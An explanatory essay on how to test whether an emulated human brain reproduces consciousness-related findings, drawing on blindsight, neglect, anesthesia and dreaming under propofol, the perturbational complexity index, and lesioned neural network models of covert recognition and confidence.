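Bhatla and colleagues produced blindsight-like behavior in mice without damaging V1, by temporarily suppressing the hippocampus, a structure better known for its role in memory. Permanent damage to either structure alone had only a minor effect on vision, but damage to both produced blindsight-like behavior. They think each structure can compensate for the loss of the other, given time. Nobody knows whether this is true of people.

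### What an emulation would have to include

To reproduce blindsight, an emulation would need the LGN, the superior colliculus, the pulvinar and connections of roughly the right strength from these to the later visual areas. The operator would also need to know which fibers the patient's stroke had cut. If the emulated woman lost V1 and then pointed at random, she would resemble the 12 patients who scored at chance, so without that knowledge the operator couldn't call the emulation inaccurate.

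Losing V1 also changes the rest of the visual system over time. Retinal cells that send signals to the brain die off, and the optic tract gets much thinner. Scans of G.Y. suggest that his cortex has reorganized considerably since his accident. An emulation might have to run for years of simulated time to match him, though months might be enough to match someone with a recent stroke. The patients in the 2015 study by Ajina and colleagues had lost V1 as adults, so blindsight doesn't seem to require a childhood injury like G.Y.'s.

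It's unclear how much of this time blindsight itself requires. Nicholas Humphrey met the monkey Helen a year after Weiskrantz had removed her V1, when she seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness* he recalls sitting with her and offering treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a few hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. A few hours is little time to grow new pathways, so she may have been able to see well enough to take food some time before anyone gave her a reason to try. Her later progress looks more like learning or slow reorganization. A recent study, *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, also reports that monkeys can use some visual information soon after losing V1.

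An operator should therefore test the emulated woman soon after the lesion, let her practice, and test her again after months of simulated time. If she points at random on the first day, the emulation may be wrong, or she may need to learn to use her remaining visual processing. Human patients don't usually discover blindsight on their own, since most can still see on one side and can turn their heads.

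### The burning house

Someone with neglect fails to notice or respond to things on one side, usually the left, although the damage spares basic sensation. Typically, the damage is in the right parietal lobe, toward the back and top of the brain, and V1 is intact.

In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan described a woman with neglect who looked at two drawings of a house, one above the other. The drawings were identical except that one had flames coming out of the left side of the house. She said the houses were the same. But when the experimenters asked which house she would prefer to live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't on fire. This suggested that some part of her brain had recognized the fire and influenced her choice without her being aware of it.

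Edoardo Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi showed similar drawings to other patients with neglect and published conflicting results in 1990. Some of their patients consistently preferred the burning house. A consistent preference for either house is evidence that the left side of the drawing affected the patient. But patients who had unconsciously understood that one house was on fire presumably wouldn't have wanted to live in it. These patients may have reacted only to a difference in outline or amount of detail.

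In 1992, Anna Berti and Giacomo Rizzolatti found better evidence that patients with neglect process the meaning of pictures on their neglected side. They showed patients one picture on the right and another on the neglected left at the same time, and asked them to press one key if the right-hand picture was an animal and another if it was a fruit. Patients responded faster when both pictures belonged to the same category, even if they showed, say, two different animals. Similar outlines wouldn't easily explain this effect, which occurred even in patients who denied that there was anything on the left.

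These denials raise the same problem as those in blindsight. Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, argues that the problem affects every study of unconscious perception in neglect that relies on reports. One such study, the burning-house test, closely resembles the worked example. A patient who says "different" only when a difference is obvious will call the two houses the same. When she has to choose one of them, even a weak conscious impression could decide her choice.

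Phillips examines two studies that used visual illusions. In one, Vuilleumier and Landis showed patients four notched black discs, arranged so that most people see a rectangle whose corners cover the discs. Patients marked the middle of this figure where they would have marked it on a real rectangle, so the discs on the left must have influenced where they put the mark. But when the patients compared two such figures, they often missed differences on the left. Vuilleumier and Landis concluded that the patients weren't conscious of the discs on that side.

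Phillips points out that comparing two figures requires a patient to pay attention for longer and hold more in memory than the other task does, and people with neglect find both difficult. The differences this patient missed were also in how the discs were filled in, not in the edges that produce the illusion, so she might have consciously seen the edges and still failed the comparison. In the other illusion study, later researchers found that the task's demands did affect how much patients reported.

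In *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception* (2016), Ned Block, whose use of these studies Phillips was criticizing, concedes that he never considered neglect or blindsight among the most plausible cases of unconscious perception. He prefers experiments on healthy people. In one, each eye briefly sees the same face or house in opposite colors, such as red on green for one eye and green on red for the other. The colors fuse, and people report a plain yellow square. They guess correctly whether it was a face or a house only 52.7 percent of the time, but brain areas that respond to faces and houses still become active. A strict criterion for reporting an image doesn't explain this, because the forced choices are near chance too. The experiment is good evidence of processing without experience, but not of accurate choices without experience, which is what made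 blindsight so surprising.

### Inattention and absence

Neglect is also hard to interpret because it is at least partly a disorder of attention. A person reading at her desk may not notice the hum of a computer fan until it stops. She might have heard it faintly all along, or she might have had no experience of it until the change caught her attention, and her failure to mention it doesn't show which. Similarly, a patient who ignores flames on the left side of a drawing might have no experience of them, or might experience them but be unable to use the information. Block has speculated that one form of neglect is the second kind, experience without access.

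Healthy people also miss things when they are busy, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments that showed people something unexpected while they were concentrating on a task. Many said they hadn't noticed anything, but as a group they guessed its color or location better than chance. Participants were also generally biased toward saying "no". A reviewer used the guesses to estimate how many of those counted as blind had seen something. In one experiment, 29 percent had been counted as blind, and the corrected figure was between 26 and 29 percent, depending on the question. On that estimate, the bias toward saying "no" was real but accounted for few of the failures to notice.

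The operator can use attention to tell simulated neglect from simulated blindsight. After a lesion to her right parietal lobe, the emulated woman might call the two houses the same. The operator could then put a bright marker at the left edge of each drawing and ask her to start from there. People with neglect often notice things on the left when their attention is drawn there, but attention doesn't restore normal sight after the loss of V1. If she then reported the flames, her visual system must have been able to process them, and only her lack of attention to them had kept her from mentioning them. She might even say that they hadn't been there before. The operator still wouldn't know whether she had experienced them before she noticed them.

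## Whether unresponsive people lack experience

People with blindsight or neglect can answer questions during an experiment, but anesthetized patients usually can't. Some of these patients later report dreams, and a few follow instructions during anesthesia if one hand is free to move, though doctors long took patients' silence to mean that they were experiencing nothing. Falling silent under simulated propofol is therefore not enough to show that an emulation responds to the drug as patients do.

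### Four things an anesthetic can remove

Anesthesia can take away responsiveness, awareness of the surroundings, experience, and later memory. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* criticizes brain-imaging studies that treat unresponsiveness as proof that a person has no experience. In a connected state, signals from the senses shape what a person experiences. In a disconnected state they seldom do, and any experience comes mostly from within, as in a dream. Someone with no experience is also disconnected, so a test of whether a patient can hear the surgeon doesn't show whether she is dreaming or experiencing nothing.

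| Situation | Responds | Aware of surroundings | Has experience | Remembers it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake during surgery but fully paralyzed | No | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Squeezes a hand when told to during anesthesia | Yes | Apparently | Apparently | Rarely |
| Dreams under propofol | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Has no experience | No | No | No | No |

Disease can also leave people unresponsive but conscious. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves outside the brain, in which paralysis can be so complete that the patient appears brain-dead. Some patients who recover remember having been vividly conscious.

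### How propofol acts

Propofol strengthens inhibition. Many neurons inhibit other neurons by releasing GABA, a chemical that binds to GABA-A receptors on the receiving cell. This opens a channel in the receptor that lets in chloride ions, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Propofol binds to another part of the receptor and makes the inhibition last longer. At higher concentrations, it can open the channel without GABA.

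This happens in the cortex, the thalamus and the brainstem centers that keep people awake, and it changes the brain's electrical rhythms. *Brain Activity Characteristics of Patients With Disorders of Consciousness* reviews recordings in which propofol increased two rhythms at the front of the head, delta (about 1 to 4 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 12). A common explanation for the alpha rhythm is that stronger inhibition locks the thalamus and the frontal cortex into a regular cycle. During the slower waves, large groups of cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence, which keeps a region from exchanging signals with other regions for long.

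*Broadband slow-wave modulation in posterior and anterior cortex tracks distinct states* describes one state in which the slow waves disrupt only the back of the cortex and another in which they disrupt the front as well. It predicts that a strong stimulus could wake people from the first state but not the second. The experiment tested people only with sounds, so this remains a guess.

The thalamus also becomes less active under some anesthetics. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia with Propofol* reports lower thalamic activity in people disconnected by propofol, dexmedetomidine (a sedative) or sevoflurane (an anesthetic gas), but not by S-ketamine, a form of ketamine. Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to the excitatory chemical glutamate. An operator who simulated every anesthetic by increasing inhibition would therefore simulate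 ketamine incorrectly, even if the emulated woman stopped responding when expected.

### Patients who squeeze a hand

Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant that paralyzes them, so an anesthetist can't tell whether they would otherwise respond. The isolated forearm technique, introduced in the 1970s, leaves one forearm able to move. After the patient loses responsiveness, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the relaxant out of that forearm, then injects the drug and asks the patient to squeeze a hand.

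Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tried this on 260 patients at six sites just after doctors put breathing tubes down their throats. Twelve patients (4.6 percent) responded, and five of those squeezed again to indicate pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Earlier studies had suggested rates of up to 37 percent after a painful stimulus.

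Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) found in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* that 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11 percent) responded to commands after intubation under general anesthesia. Women responded about twice as often as men, and patients who received continuous anesthetic before intubation had less than half the odds of responding. Nobody remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery, according to Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*.

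Lennertz and colleagues also tested whether patients were responding to the anesthetist's words or only to the sound of a voice. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to a nonsense statement, while four did the opposite. The difference was barely statistically significant, so some of the squeezes may not have been responses to the command. The second squeezes in the 2017 study are harder to dismiss because they depended on understanding a question about pain.

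A patient's brain rhythms, recorded through the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG), don't reliably show whether she can respond. Many researchers had taken frontal alpha and delta waves together as a sign of unconsciousness. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, decided in advance that a single patient who showed this pattern and followed a command would refute that view, and they found at least one. Commercial monitors can also indicate deep anesthesia in someone who is awake. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, mentions awake volunteers who received only a muscle relaxant. The reading on one common monitor is supposed to fall as anesthesia deepens. Anesthetists usually consider 55 to 60 deep enough for surgery, but the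 reading fell as low as 44 in these volunteers.

Pandit nevertheless doubts that the forearm results apply to other patients. People tested with the technique rarely move on their own, even during surgery, but some move when told to. Patients who receive no muscle relaxant, by contrast, may flinch when the surgeon cuts, but in two trials totaling 300 patients, none followed a spoken command at similar depths of anesthesia.

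He suggests that paralysis itself arouses the brain. When lower brain centers start a movement, they send the cortex a copy of the instruction. The cortex compares this copy with sensations from the muscles and joints. If the body hasn't moved, the mismatch rouses the cortex, and partial paralysis might rouse it just enough for a patient to follow a command. This fits a large British audit in which accidental awareness occurred in about 1 in 8,000 patients given a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 of those not given one. But fully paralyzed patients can't show that they are too lightly anesthetized, which could account for much of the difference.

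If Pandit is right, the simulated body matters too. An emulated woman whose arms never move when her brain signals them to might, like a paralyzed patient, be more easily roused than someone who can move. The operator would need to test her both with her simulated muscles working and with them blocked.

### Dreams under propofol

Dreaming is much more common than responding to commands. In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) reviewed 157 studies covering 87,866 people. In large clinical trials, typically 3 to 8 percent of patients recalled a dream, while in experiments on volunteers, often 40 to 80 percent did. For propofol alone, the experimental results ranged from 0 to 77 percent. Most dreams were pleasant and about ordinary things such as family, work and vacations. Patients who dreamed were no more likely to have been aware of their surgery, so dreaming doesn't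 seem to be a sign that the anesthetic was too weak.

Much of the difference between hospital and laboratory results probably comes from the timing of the interviews. Patients recall more dreams when questioned immediately after waking, and nearly a quarter of the adult clinical studies included interviews more than 24 hours later. In a 2018 study, Linda Radek and colleagues repeatedly woke volunteers and questioned them at once. The volunteers reported experiences after 74 percent of awakenings from propofol and 90 percent of awakenings from dexmedetomidine.

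Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with 20 healthy volunteers in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*. They raised each volunteer's dose until only a loud call and a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. Without stopping the drug, they woke each volunteer up to three times and asked what they had experienced. Of 52 awakenings, 24 produced a report of experience, such as having been part of a wolf pack, five produced a report of none, and 23 produced nothing usable.

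Just over 80 percent of the usable reports therefore described experience, but these made up only 46 percent of all awakenings. Applying the larger figure to all awakenings means assuming that people who couldn't answer had dreamed about as often as people who could. Those who couldn't answer may have been more deeply sedated and dreamed less, or they may have dreamed just as much and been too confused to say so.

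### Why a missing report is ambiguous

Propofol impairs memory, often at doses too low to stop people from responding. A patient who reports no experience might have had none, or might have had one and forgotten it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 volunteers dream under a drug and half of the dreamers forget. Thirty will report a dream and 70 will report nothing, but 30 of those 70 (43 percent) did dream. A second drug that causes dreams in only 30 volunteers, all of whom remember, would produce the same reports. Asking sooner might help distinguish the drugs, but volunteers can't answer while they are unresponsive.

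Positive reports can be wrong too. A volunteer might invent a dream to please the experimenter, or have one while waking up and think it happened earlier. Telling patients beforehand that they will visit a favorite place makes them recall more dreams, but it's unclear whether they have more dreams or are just more willing to report them. Bajwa and colleagues tried to check for invention and forgetting by asking volunteers to repeat five words and to name the countries of real and made-up cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely made up answers. This suggests that they could give sensible reports once awake, but not that they remembered everything from before they woke.

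Repeated awakenings of a human volunteer aren't quite alike, because each one leaves the volunteer easier to rouse for a while and propofol builds up in body fat. With an emulated woman, an operator could save her state at every minute of one long sedation, then start a separate run from each saved state and remove the drug, so that every run contained a first awakening. The operator could also simulate the drug everywhere except the hippocampus, which helps form memories. If she then reported twice as many dreams, forgetting would be a likely explanation for the lower number under the full drug, although an undrugged hippocampus might also cause extra dreams.

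### Waking people from sleep

Sleep researchers face the same difficulty. In the serial-awakening method, they wake a sleeper many times a night and ask what was going through her mind just before she woke. She may describe an experience, say she had one but can't say what it was, or report none. These reports show that dreaming also occurs outside rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, contrary to what people once thought. Sleepers woken from non-REM sleep report some experience in up to about 70 percent of cases.

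Francesca Siclari and colleagues used the method with 256-electrode caps in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017). One experiment woke 32 people 233 times, and another woke seven trained people 815 times. When people reported an experience, slow-wave activity had been lower toward the back of the cortex than when they reported none, in both REM and non-REM sleep. The difference also appeared when people knew they had been dreaming but couldn't remember the dream, so it isn't only a sign of good recall. In a further experiment, the researchers monitored this region during non-REM sleep and predicted with about 87 percent accuracy whether the sleeper would report a dream.

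Siclari's group called the region a "posterior hot zone", and some researchers think activity there is enough for experience without the frontal lobes. Supporters of frontal theories reply that EEG could easily miss a small but important frontal signal, so failing to find one is weak evidence. The result has also been hard to reproduce. In a study by William Wong and colleagues (2020), analysts who did not know which recordings of non-REM sleep had preceded dreams found no reliable difference in the strength of the rhythms.

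Larger datasets should help. In 2025, Wong and colleagues published a database that combines 20 sets of recordings, with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. In their first analyses, they could predict reports of experience from EEG at better than chance in both REM and non-REM sleep. This supports the idea that dreaming leaves some trace in the EEG, but doesn't show that the trace is confined to the back of the cortex.

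Results under anesthesia don't favor the back of the brain alone either. Sikka and colleagues describe work by Cameron Casey and colleagues, who compared the last 20 seconds of EEG before awakenings from propofol and dexmedetomidine. When people reported no experience, slow activity was stronger relative to fast activity in areas at both the front and the back.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

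The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how the brain responds to a disturbance, so the person doesn't have to say or do anything. Its designers based it on the idea, shared by integrated information theory and some other theories, that a conscious brain can combine signals from many areas while those areas still behave differently from one another. The original method has five steps.

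1. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons beneath it fire. Researchers repeat the pulse a few hundred times.
2. An EEG cap records the response over the following fraction of a second, and the researchers average the repetitions to remove unrelated activity.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals. It then fills in a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where activity clearly exceeds its level before the pulse and 0 elsewhere.
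4. A compression algorithm called Lempel–Ziv reads the grid as one long string of digits and counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the string.
5. The researchers divide by roughly the count they would expect from a random string of the same length with the same share of 1s.

If the grid has L entries, c distinct patterns and a proportion p of 1s, the result is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

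The string 0101010101010101, for example, needs only three patterns: 0, then 1, then a repeat of what came before. The less regular string 0001101001000101 is just as long but needs six.

A brain scores high only if its response is both widespread and varied. If the response stays near the coil and soon dies away, most of the grid is empty and the score is low. If the response spreads everywhere but every area does the same thing, the score is also low, because the rows repeat each other and compress well.

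### PCI under propofol, xenon and ketamine

Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the index in 2013. Healthy people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67. Scores in dreamless sleep and under anesthetics including xenon and propofol were about 0.31 or less.

Those results left open whether PCI measured experience or just wakefulness and responsiveness. Simone Sarasso and colleagues addressed this in 2015 by giving 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding, measuring PCI, and interviewing them afterward. Ketamine was the important case because it blocks awareness of the surroundings well enough for surgery but can cause vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences.

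The volunteers given propofol or xenon reported no experience and had low PCI. Propofol made the brain's response weak and local, while xenon produced a large slow wave that spread widely but was much the same everywhere. Everyone given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams, and their brains' responses to the pulse were nearly as complex as when they were awake. PCI is also high in REM sleep, when people usually dream, so it doesn't simply measure whether someone can respond or is aware of their surroundings.

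Experiments on rats suggest how anesthetics reduce the index. Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the cortex directly through electrodes. Responses were complex when the rats were awake and much simpler under propofol and sevoflurane. A brief loss of fast activity seemed to cut the response short, probably because the stimulated neurons stopped firing and couldn't keep exchanging signals with others.

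### What PCI was calibrated on

Nobody can calibrate PCI against experience directly, so in 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a cutoff using 150 people who could report, either at the time or after waking, whether they had experienced anything. They counted people as conscious if they reported an experience, including after REM sleep or ketamine, and as unconscious if they were unresponsive and reported nothing on waking. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups perfectly. Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine scored above it. Those nine might well have been conscious, but they couldn't confirm it.

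Any mistake in the reports carries over into the calibration. If some of the people given propofol dreamed and forgot, the "unconscious" group contained conscious people, and a low score might indicate a state in which people form few memories. The ketamine result doesn't rule this out, because people remember their ketamine dreams. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, which reanalyzes recordings from several of these experiments, also defines unconscious states by reports of no experience.

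Bajwa and colleagues tested PCI within a single state, where it should be most useful. They used a newer version that counts changes in the pattern of the response and has a different scale. The average fell from 53.6 in waking to 22.1 under propofol, as expected. But among the sedated volunteers it was 21.7 before reports of experience and 27.3 before reports of none, which is the opposite of the expected order, though the difference was not statistically significant.

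This is weaker evidence against PCI than it seems, because only five awakenings produced a clear report of no experience, and a short dream could have fallen outside the PCI recording, which lasted several minutes and ended a minute before the volunteer woke. Bajwa and colleagues mention a sleep study by Jaakko Nieminen and colleagues that found differences in the response to pulses just before waking, but not to earlier pulses. But a simpler EEG measure taken in the final minute also failed to distinguish dreamers from non-dreamers under propofol. Bajwa and colleagues recommend that researchers stop calling low-complexity states unconscious.

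The low average PCI is a problem in itself, since most of the usable reports described an experience. PCI may measure how rich an experience is, and propofol dreams may be less rich than waking life. A sleep study cited by Bajwa and colleagues offers little support for this, at least for the simpler EEG measure, which wasn't reliably related to how vivid or varied people's dreams were.

Dose might explain why Sarasso's volunteers reported nothing and Bajwa's reported so much. The reanalyzed propofol recordings began at a target of 3 micrograms per milliliter of blood plasma, while the median in Bajwa's experiment was 2. Bajwa's volunteers also answered as soon as they woke, while still receiving the drug. A figure for how often people dream under propofol would be misleading without the dose and the time of the interview.

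Other measures of complexity have similar limits. Varley, Luppi and colleagues (2020), in *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia*, found that several measures taken from brain scans changed as sedation deepened, in two separate groups of people. But they didn't compare people who had dreamed with people who hadn't. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* describes anesthetized rats whose EEG became more complex when researchers chemically stimulated the cortex, although the rats didn't wake up. Since rats can't report dreams, nobody knows whether the added complexity came with any experience.

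### What the emulation should reproduce

The operator should therefore compare the emulated woman with people across several drugs. The figures below for reports come from the experiments that Sikka and colleagues reviewed.

| Drug, at a dose that stops responses | Volunteers who report a dream | Response to a magnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0% to 77% | Weak and local, with low complexity |
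| Xenon | 0% to 70% | Large and widespread but uniform, with low complexity |
| Ketamine | 44% to 100%, often vivid | Widespread and varied, close to waking |

All three drugs should make her unresponsive, but under ketamine her response to the pulse should remain complex, and she should usually have vivid memories afterward. A crude simulation that just weakened every connection would make her unresponsive without reproducing these effects of ketamine. The changes should also depend on dose. As the operator raises the dose of simulated propofol, she should become forgetful before she becomes unresponsive, and at some doses shouting and a pinch should still be able to wake her.

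The ranges for dreaming under propofol and xenon are so wide that almost any number of dreams would fit. A stricter test is to compare reports from the same emulation after different delays. She should report more dreams if the operator asks as soon as she wakes than if he waits a day, and the size of the difference should depend on how much the drug impairs her memory. If she described a dream as clearly the next day as on waking, after a dose of propofol that makes people forget, the simulated drug would probably be missing one of propofol's main effects, even if she had stopped answering at the right dose.

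## What lesioned neural networks reproduce

Researchers have been lesioning small simulated neural networks since about 1990, though nobody can yet do the same to an emulated human brain. The units in these networks do little more than add up their inputs and pass on the result, and hardly anyone thinks the networks are conscious. Yet after damage, some of them do well on one test and badly on another, much as patients with brain damage do. A defender of the lesion test therefore has to explain why the same scores would be stronger evidence of consciousness when they come from an emulation.

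### Covert recognition of faces

People with prosopagnosia can see faces but can't recognize them, even those of friends and family. Some still show recognition on indirect tests, and researchers call this covert recognition. One natural explanation is that their face-recognition system works normally but is disconnected from the systems needed for consciousness.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed instead that the system is damaged but not destroyed. Their model had groups of units for faces, for facts about people such as their occupations, and for names. Two-way connections joined the groups through additional "hidden" units. Training adjusted the connections until a person's face brought up the right facts and name, and the name brought up the right face. After the researchers removed units from the visual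 part, the model was bad at naming faces but still showed covert recognition in three tasks.

- *Relearning.* The damaged model learned to pair faces with their correct names faster than with wrong ones, because the surviving connections already favored the correct names.
- *Speed of perception.* Its visual units settled into a stable pattern sooner for familiar faces than for new ones, because training had tuned the connections among them to the familiar faces.
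- *Priming.* A face that the model couldn't name still affected how quickly it classified someone else's name by occupation. A politician's face weakly activated the units for "politician", which helped with another politician's name and interfered with an actor's.

No part of the model represents consciousness, so the visual units can't have been disconnected from such a part. The same damaged units produce both the failure and the success, and the tests differ in how good a signal they require.

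An example with invented numbers shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that after the damage, a d′ of only 1 separates the right person's signal from each wrong person's. If the model must choose between two people, it will be right 76 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of the two intervals. If it must choose among 40 people, the right signal must be stronger than 39 others, and it will be right only about 15 percent of the time. If it also gives a name only when one clearly stands out, it will hardly ever name anyone.

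Two years earlier, in *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues had modeled a patient called P.H., who couldn't recognize people he knew but responded normally to their faces on indirect tests. When they changed a single set of connections, the model behaved like P.H. in tests of priming and interference. Both models show covert recognition, though one has a damaged visual system and the other has altered connections. An operator who saw covert recognition in an emulation would therefore know that some information about faces had survived, but not which kind of damage P.H. had.

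Farah and colleagues suggested that their explanation might apply to other separations between conscious and unconscious perception. It fits blindsight fairly well, since a weak signal might be enough for pointing but not for a confident "yes". Under this explanation, a person with a weak signal could have a weak experience or none, so both Phillips and his critics could accept it.

### An outdated criterion

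A weak signal doesn't explain why someone with blindsight sets such a strict criterion. Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight*, suggest that the brain fails to keep track of how strong its visual signals usually are. People learn how large their internal response tends to be when something is there and when nothing is. After V1 damage, the responses shrink, but the brain still judges them by the old standard.

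Suppose a woman's signal used to average 4 when a light appeared and 0 when none did, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The sensible criterion for her was 2, halfway between the averages. Then a stroke reduces the average for a light to 1.

| Invented example | Average signal from a light | Criterion | Says "seen" when there is a light | Says "seen" when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
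| Before the stroke | 4 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| After it, with the old criterion | 1 | 2 | 16% | 2% |
| After it, with an updated criterion | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

The second row describes the cautious observer from the earlier discussion of blindsight. On Ko and Lau's account, she has kept a criterion that was right for her earlier eyesight, rather than become more cautious.

*A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight* lists four features for a model to reproduce: a very strict criterion, low confidence, confidence that poorly predicts accuracy, and lower sensitivity in detection than forced choices would suggest. The simulations reproduced all four qualitatively. The old criterion directly explains the strictness and makes the low confidence unsurprising. The other two features need a further explanation, probably that the record of the signals is unreliable as well as outdated. A criterion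 that varied from trial to trial, as G.Y.'s may, would explain the lower sensitivity in detection.

G.Y. lost his V1 at eight and had decades to learn what his new signals were like, so if he still uses the old criterion, something must be preventing the update. Ko and Lau suspect that damage to V1 also affects the prefrontal cortex, which probably keeps the record. In an emulation, even a healthy record would be out of date right after a simulated lesion, so the emulated woman should deny seeing most lights on the first day. If her prefrontal cortex could still learn, she should report more of them with practice. If she didn't, the operator could look for what had stopped the learning.

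Her new reports would not necessarily mean that her sight had returned. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that the criterion and confidence ratings show what a patient experiences. Ko and Lau had written that experience in blindsight is too hard to define for a computational theory to explain, so they chose to explain patterns of behavior that "presumably reflect the disturbed nature of conscious awareness". Their simulation may model G.Y.'s answers well even if that presumption is wrong.

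### Networks that bet on their own answers

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built networks that give an answer and then bet on it. They modeled the experiments in which Persaud's group had G.Y. bet on his visual judgments. In the model, the network judged where a stimulus had appeared.

Each model consists of two connected networks. The first receives a pattern representing a stimulus at some position and outputs a reconstruction of it. The most active output unit counts as the answer. The second network contains a comparator, a set of units that compute the first network's input minus its output. Two further units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet, each receive a weighted sum of these differences. The second network was trained to bet high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong.

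Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 of these models and then tested them on the same patterns with and without added noise. Noise lowered the share of right answers only from 80 percent to 78.5 percent, but it lowered the share of good bets (high on right answers, low on wrong ones) from 66 percent to 48.5 percent. Noise presumably makes the input and output differ at many positions at once, so the comparator registers a large error even when the most active unit is in the right place.

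We can also calculate from the published percentages how often the network and G.Y. each bet high after a right answer and after a wrong one, which allows a closer comparison.

| | Right answers | Good bets | Bet high when right | Bet high when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.Y., weak stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| G.Y., strong stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
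| Networks, clear patterns | 80% | 66% | 63% | 22.5% |

Even with noise, the networks bet high four times as often after a right answer as after a wrong one, whereas G.Y.'s bets on weak stimuli carried no useful information about whether he was right. Treating the networks' two rates as hits and false alarms gives their bets a sensitivity of about 1.1 for clear patterns and 1.0 for noisy ones. So noise mostly made the networks bet low more often, and hardly affected their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A measure that counts only good bets can't distinguish a shift toward low bets from a loss of this ability, which is close to Phillips's complaint about the experiments with G.Y.

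Pasquali and colleagues also modeled two experiments on healthy people. In one, people learned to recognize letter strings that followed hidden rules, and in the other they chose cards from decks with different payoffs. To make the betting worse, the researchers shortened the first network's training in the letter task and slowed the second network's learning in the card task. Each change is reasonable, but the three results came from three separate adjustments, and a single kind of damage that produced all of them would have been more impressive.

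They could have produced blindsight more easily by cutting the connections between the first network and the second, but they decided against it because this "would obviously result in a dissociation". If the betting units receive nothing from the network that answers, the bets no longer depend on the answers.

### Removing a self-model

Phua's 2025 preprint, *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, reports a lesion much like the one Pasquali and colleagues rejected. Phua's agents move around a small grid. One of two cues appears, partly hidden by noise, and the agent goes to one of two zones to indicate which cue it was. On half the trials, it also gives a confidence rating between 0 and 1.

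The agent keeps information in a workspace with four memory slots. A second component, the "self-model", receives a summary of the workspace, the agent's other internal activity and the action it is about to take. The agent learned its actions by imitating a program that always chose the right one. A separate training signal taught it to predict whether its answer would be right.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each one both intact and with the self-model's output replaced by zeros. Average accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 percent, but Type 2 sensitivity fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50 in all 20. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight.

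The result follows from the wiring. The part of the agent that chooses actions reads the workspace directly, so it doesn't need the self-model. The confidence output reads only from the self-model. When the self-model sent only zeros, the confidence output stayed at about 0.54 whatever the agent did. A constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so Type 2 sensitivity has to be 0.50.

Another of Phua's lesions is more informative because no one could have predicted its result from the wiring diagram alone. Phua switched off the workspace but left the self-model in place, still receiving the agent's other internal activity and its intended action. Type 2 sensitivity fell to about 0.49, and the agents declined to bet on 14 percent of trials, up from 4 percent before the lesion. The self-model could have kept predicting success from its remaining inputs, or become falsely certain,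 but it did neither.

Phua also varied the number of workspace slots in a task where agents had to remember two cues and report them in turn. Agents got both right 99.5 percent of the time with four slots, 28 percent with two, and never with none. Agents with no slots were bound to fail because cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. But the design didn't guarantee the drop with two slots, which might have been enough for two cues.

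Phua adapted the perturbational complexity index (PCI) by giving agents a pulse of noise and measuring how well the activity that followed could be compressed. Agents with a workspace that shares information scored 0.33, while simpler agents without one scored 0.78 and 0.84, though one might expect a workspace to raise the score. Phua explains that a shared workspace makes different parts of the agent do similar things, so the activity compresses well and scores low, while a disorganized failure looks complex.

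Phua doesn't think this refutes PCI in people. The agent's score comes from a different kind of recording and is on a different scale, so the human cutoff of 0.31 doesn't apply to it. An emulation would be much more like a brain than these agents are, but before using the cutoff, an operator would still have to check that the index rose and fell with the emulation's states as it does in people.

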